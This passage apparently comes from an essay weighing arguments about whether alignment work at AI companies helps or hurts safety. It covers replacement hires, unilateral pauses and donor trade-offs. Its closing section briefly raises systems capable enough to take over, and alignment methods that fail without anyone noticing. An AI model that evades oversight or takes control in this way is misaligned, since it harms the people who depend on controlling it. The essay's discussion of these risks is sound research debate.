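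Halberstadt's first point is strongest for ordinary product work, which Marks agrees other people can do. It is weaker for the rare researcher who changes a company's direction, as Irving did at DeepMind. Marks also disagrees with Halberstadt about influence. He thinks staff pressure matters little at Anthropic, where he has found the leadership responsive to good arguments, and that employees everywhere will lose leverage as AI takes over more of the research. A commenter on Ngo's essay called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count the good effects of one's work as counterfactual but not the bad ones. Halberstadt's argument is open to the same complaint unless the replacement would do less for safety.

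Staying doesn't have to mean working on ever stronger models. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposed that a company stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. The company could keep earning money from its existing models, and better alignment would help. Some of that money might later pay for a larger training run, which is how critics think RLHF indirectly did its damage. Still, a popular product speeds up a company's AI progress much less if the company isn't training stronger models.

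People outside the companies face a related choice about where to put money and effort. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) began on different sides and exchanged and revised statements in private until both were ready to publish. They convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer together. If alignment work speeds up AI, a donor who funds both alignment and slowing AI partly undoes their own work. Suppose that $1 million spent on slowing AI delays it by ten days, and the same amount spent on alignment speeds it up by three. A donor who gives $1 million to each gains only seven days of delay, along with whatever the alignment research achieves.

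### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

One unresolved dispute dates from 2020, when Critch and Christiano disagreed over whether companies hold back a model that misbehaves or release it anyway. Companies could provide evidence by publishing how often alignment faults have delayed a release, and for how long.

People also disagree about who replaces a researcher who leaves. Halberstadt expects someone equally skilled but less worried about safety. Ngo thinks that, in the years before ChatGPT, most replacements were likely to share the same worries. Both could be right about their own period, since far more engineers want these jobs now. Records of who filled vacant alignment posts, and what they worked on, would help settle the question.

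The effect of fixing visible failures is less certain. Halberstadt reports the argument that fixing today's faults removes warnings that might lead people to pause AI research. This argument assumes that governments would respond to a frightening incident with a pause, but they might accept a quick repair instead.

The largest disagreement is over whether methods that work on current models will still work on systems far more capable than people. Marks thinks they have a reasonable chance of working if each generation of models helps align the next. Ngo thinks companies could follow that plan until it fails without noticing that anything is wrong. Researchers can test whether a method carries over from one model to a somewhat larger one, but such tests can't rule out a failure that appears only when a system is strong enough to take over. Nielsen thinks that even a method that passed every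 test would leave open who controls the system and what they use it for.
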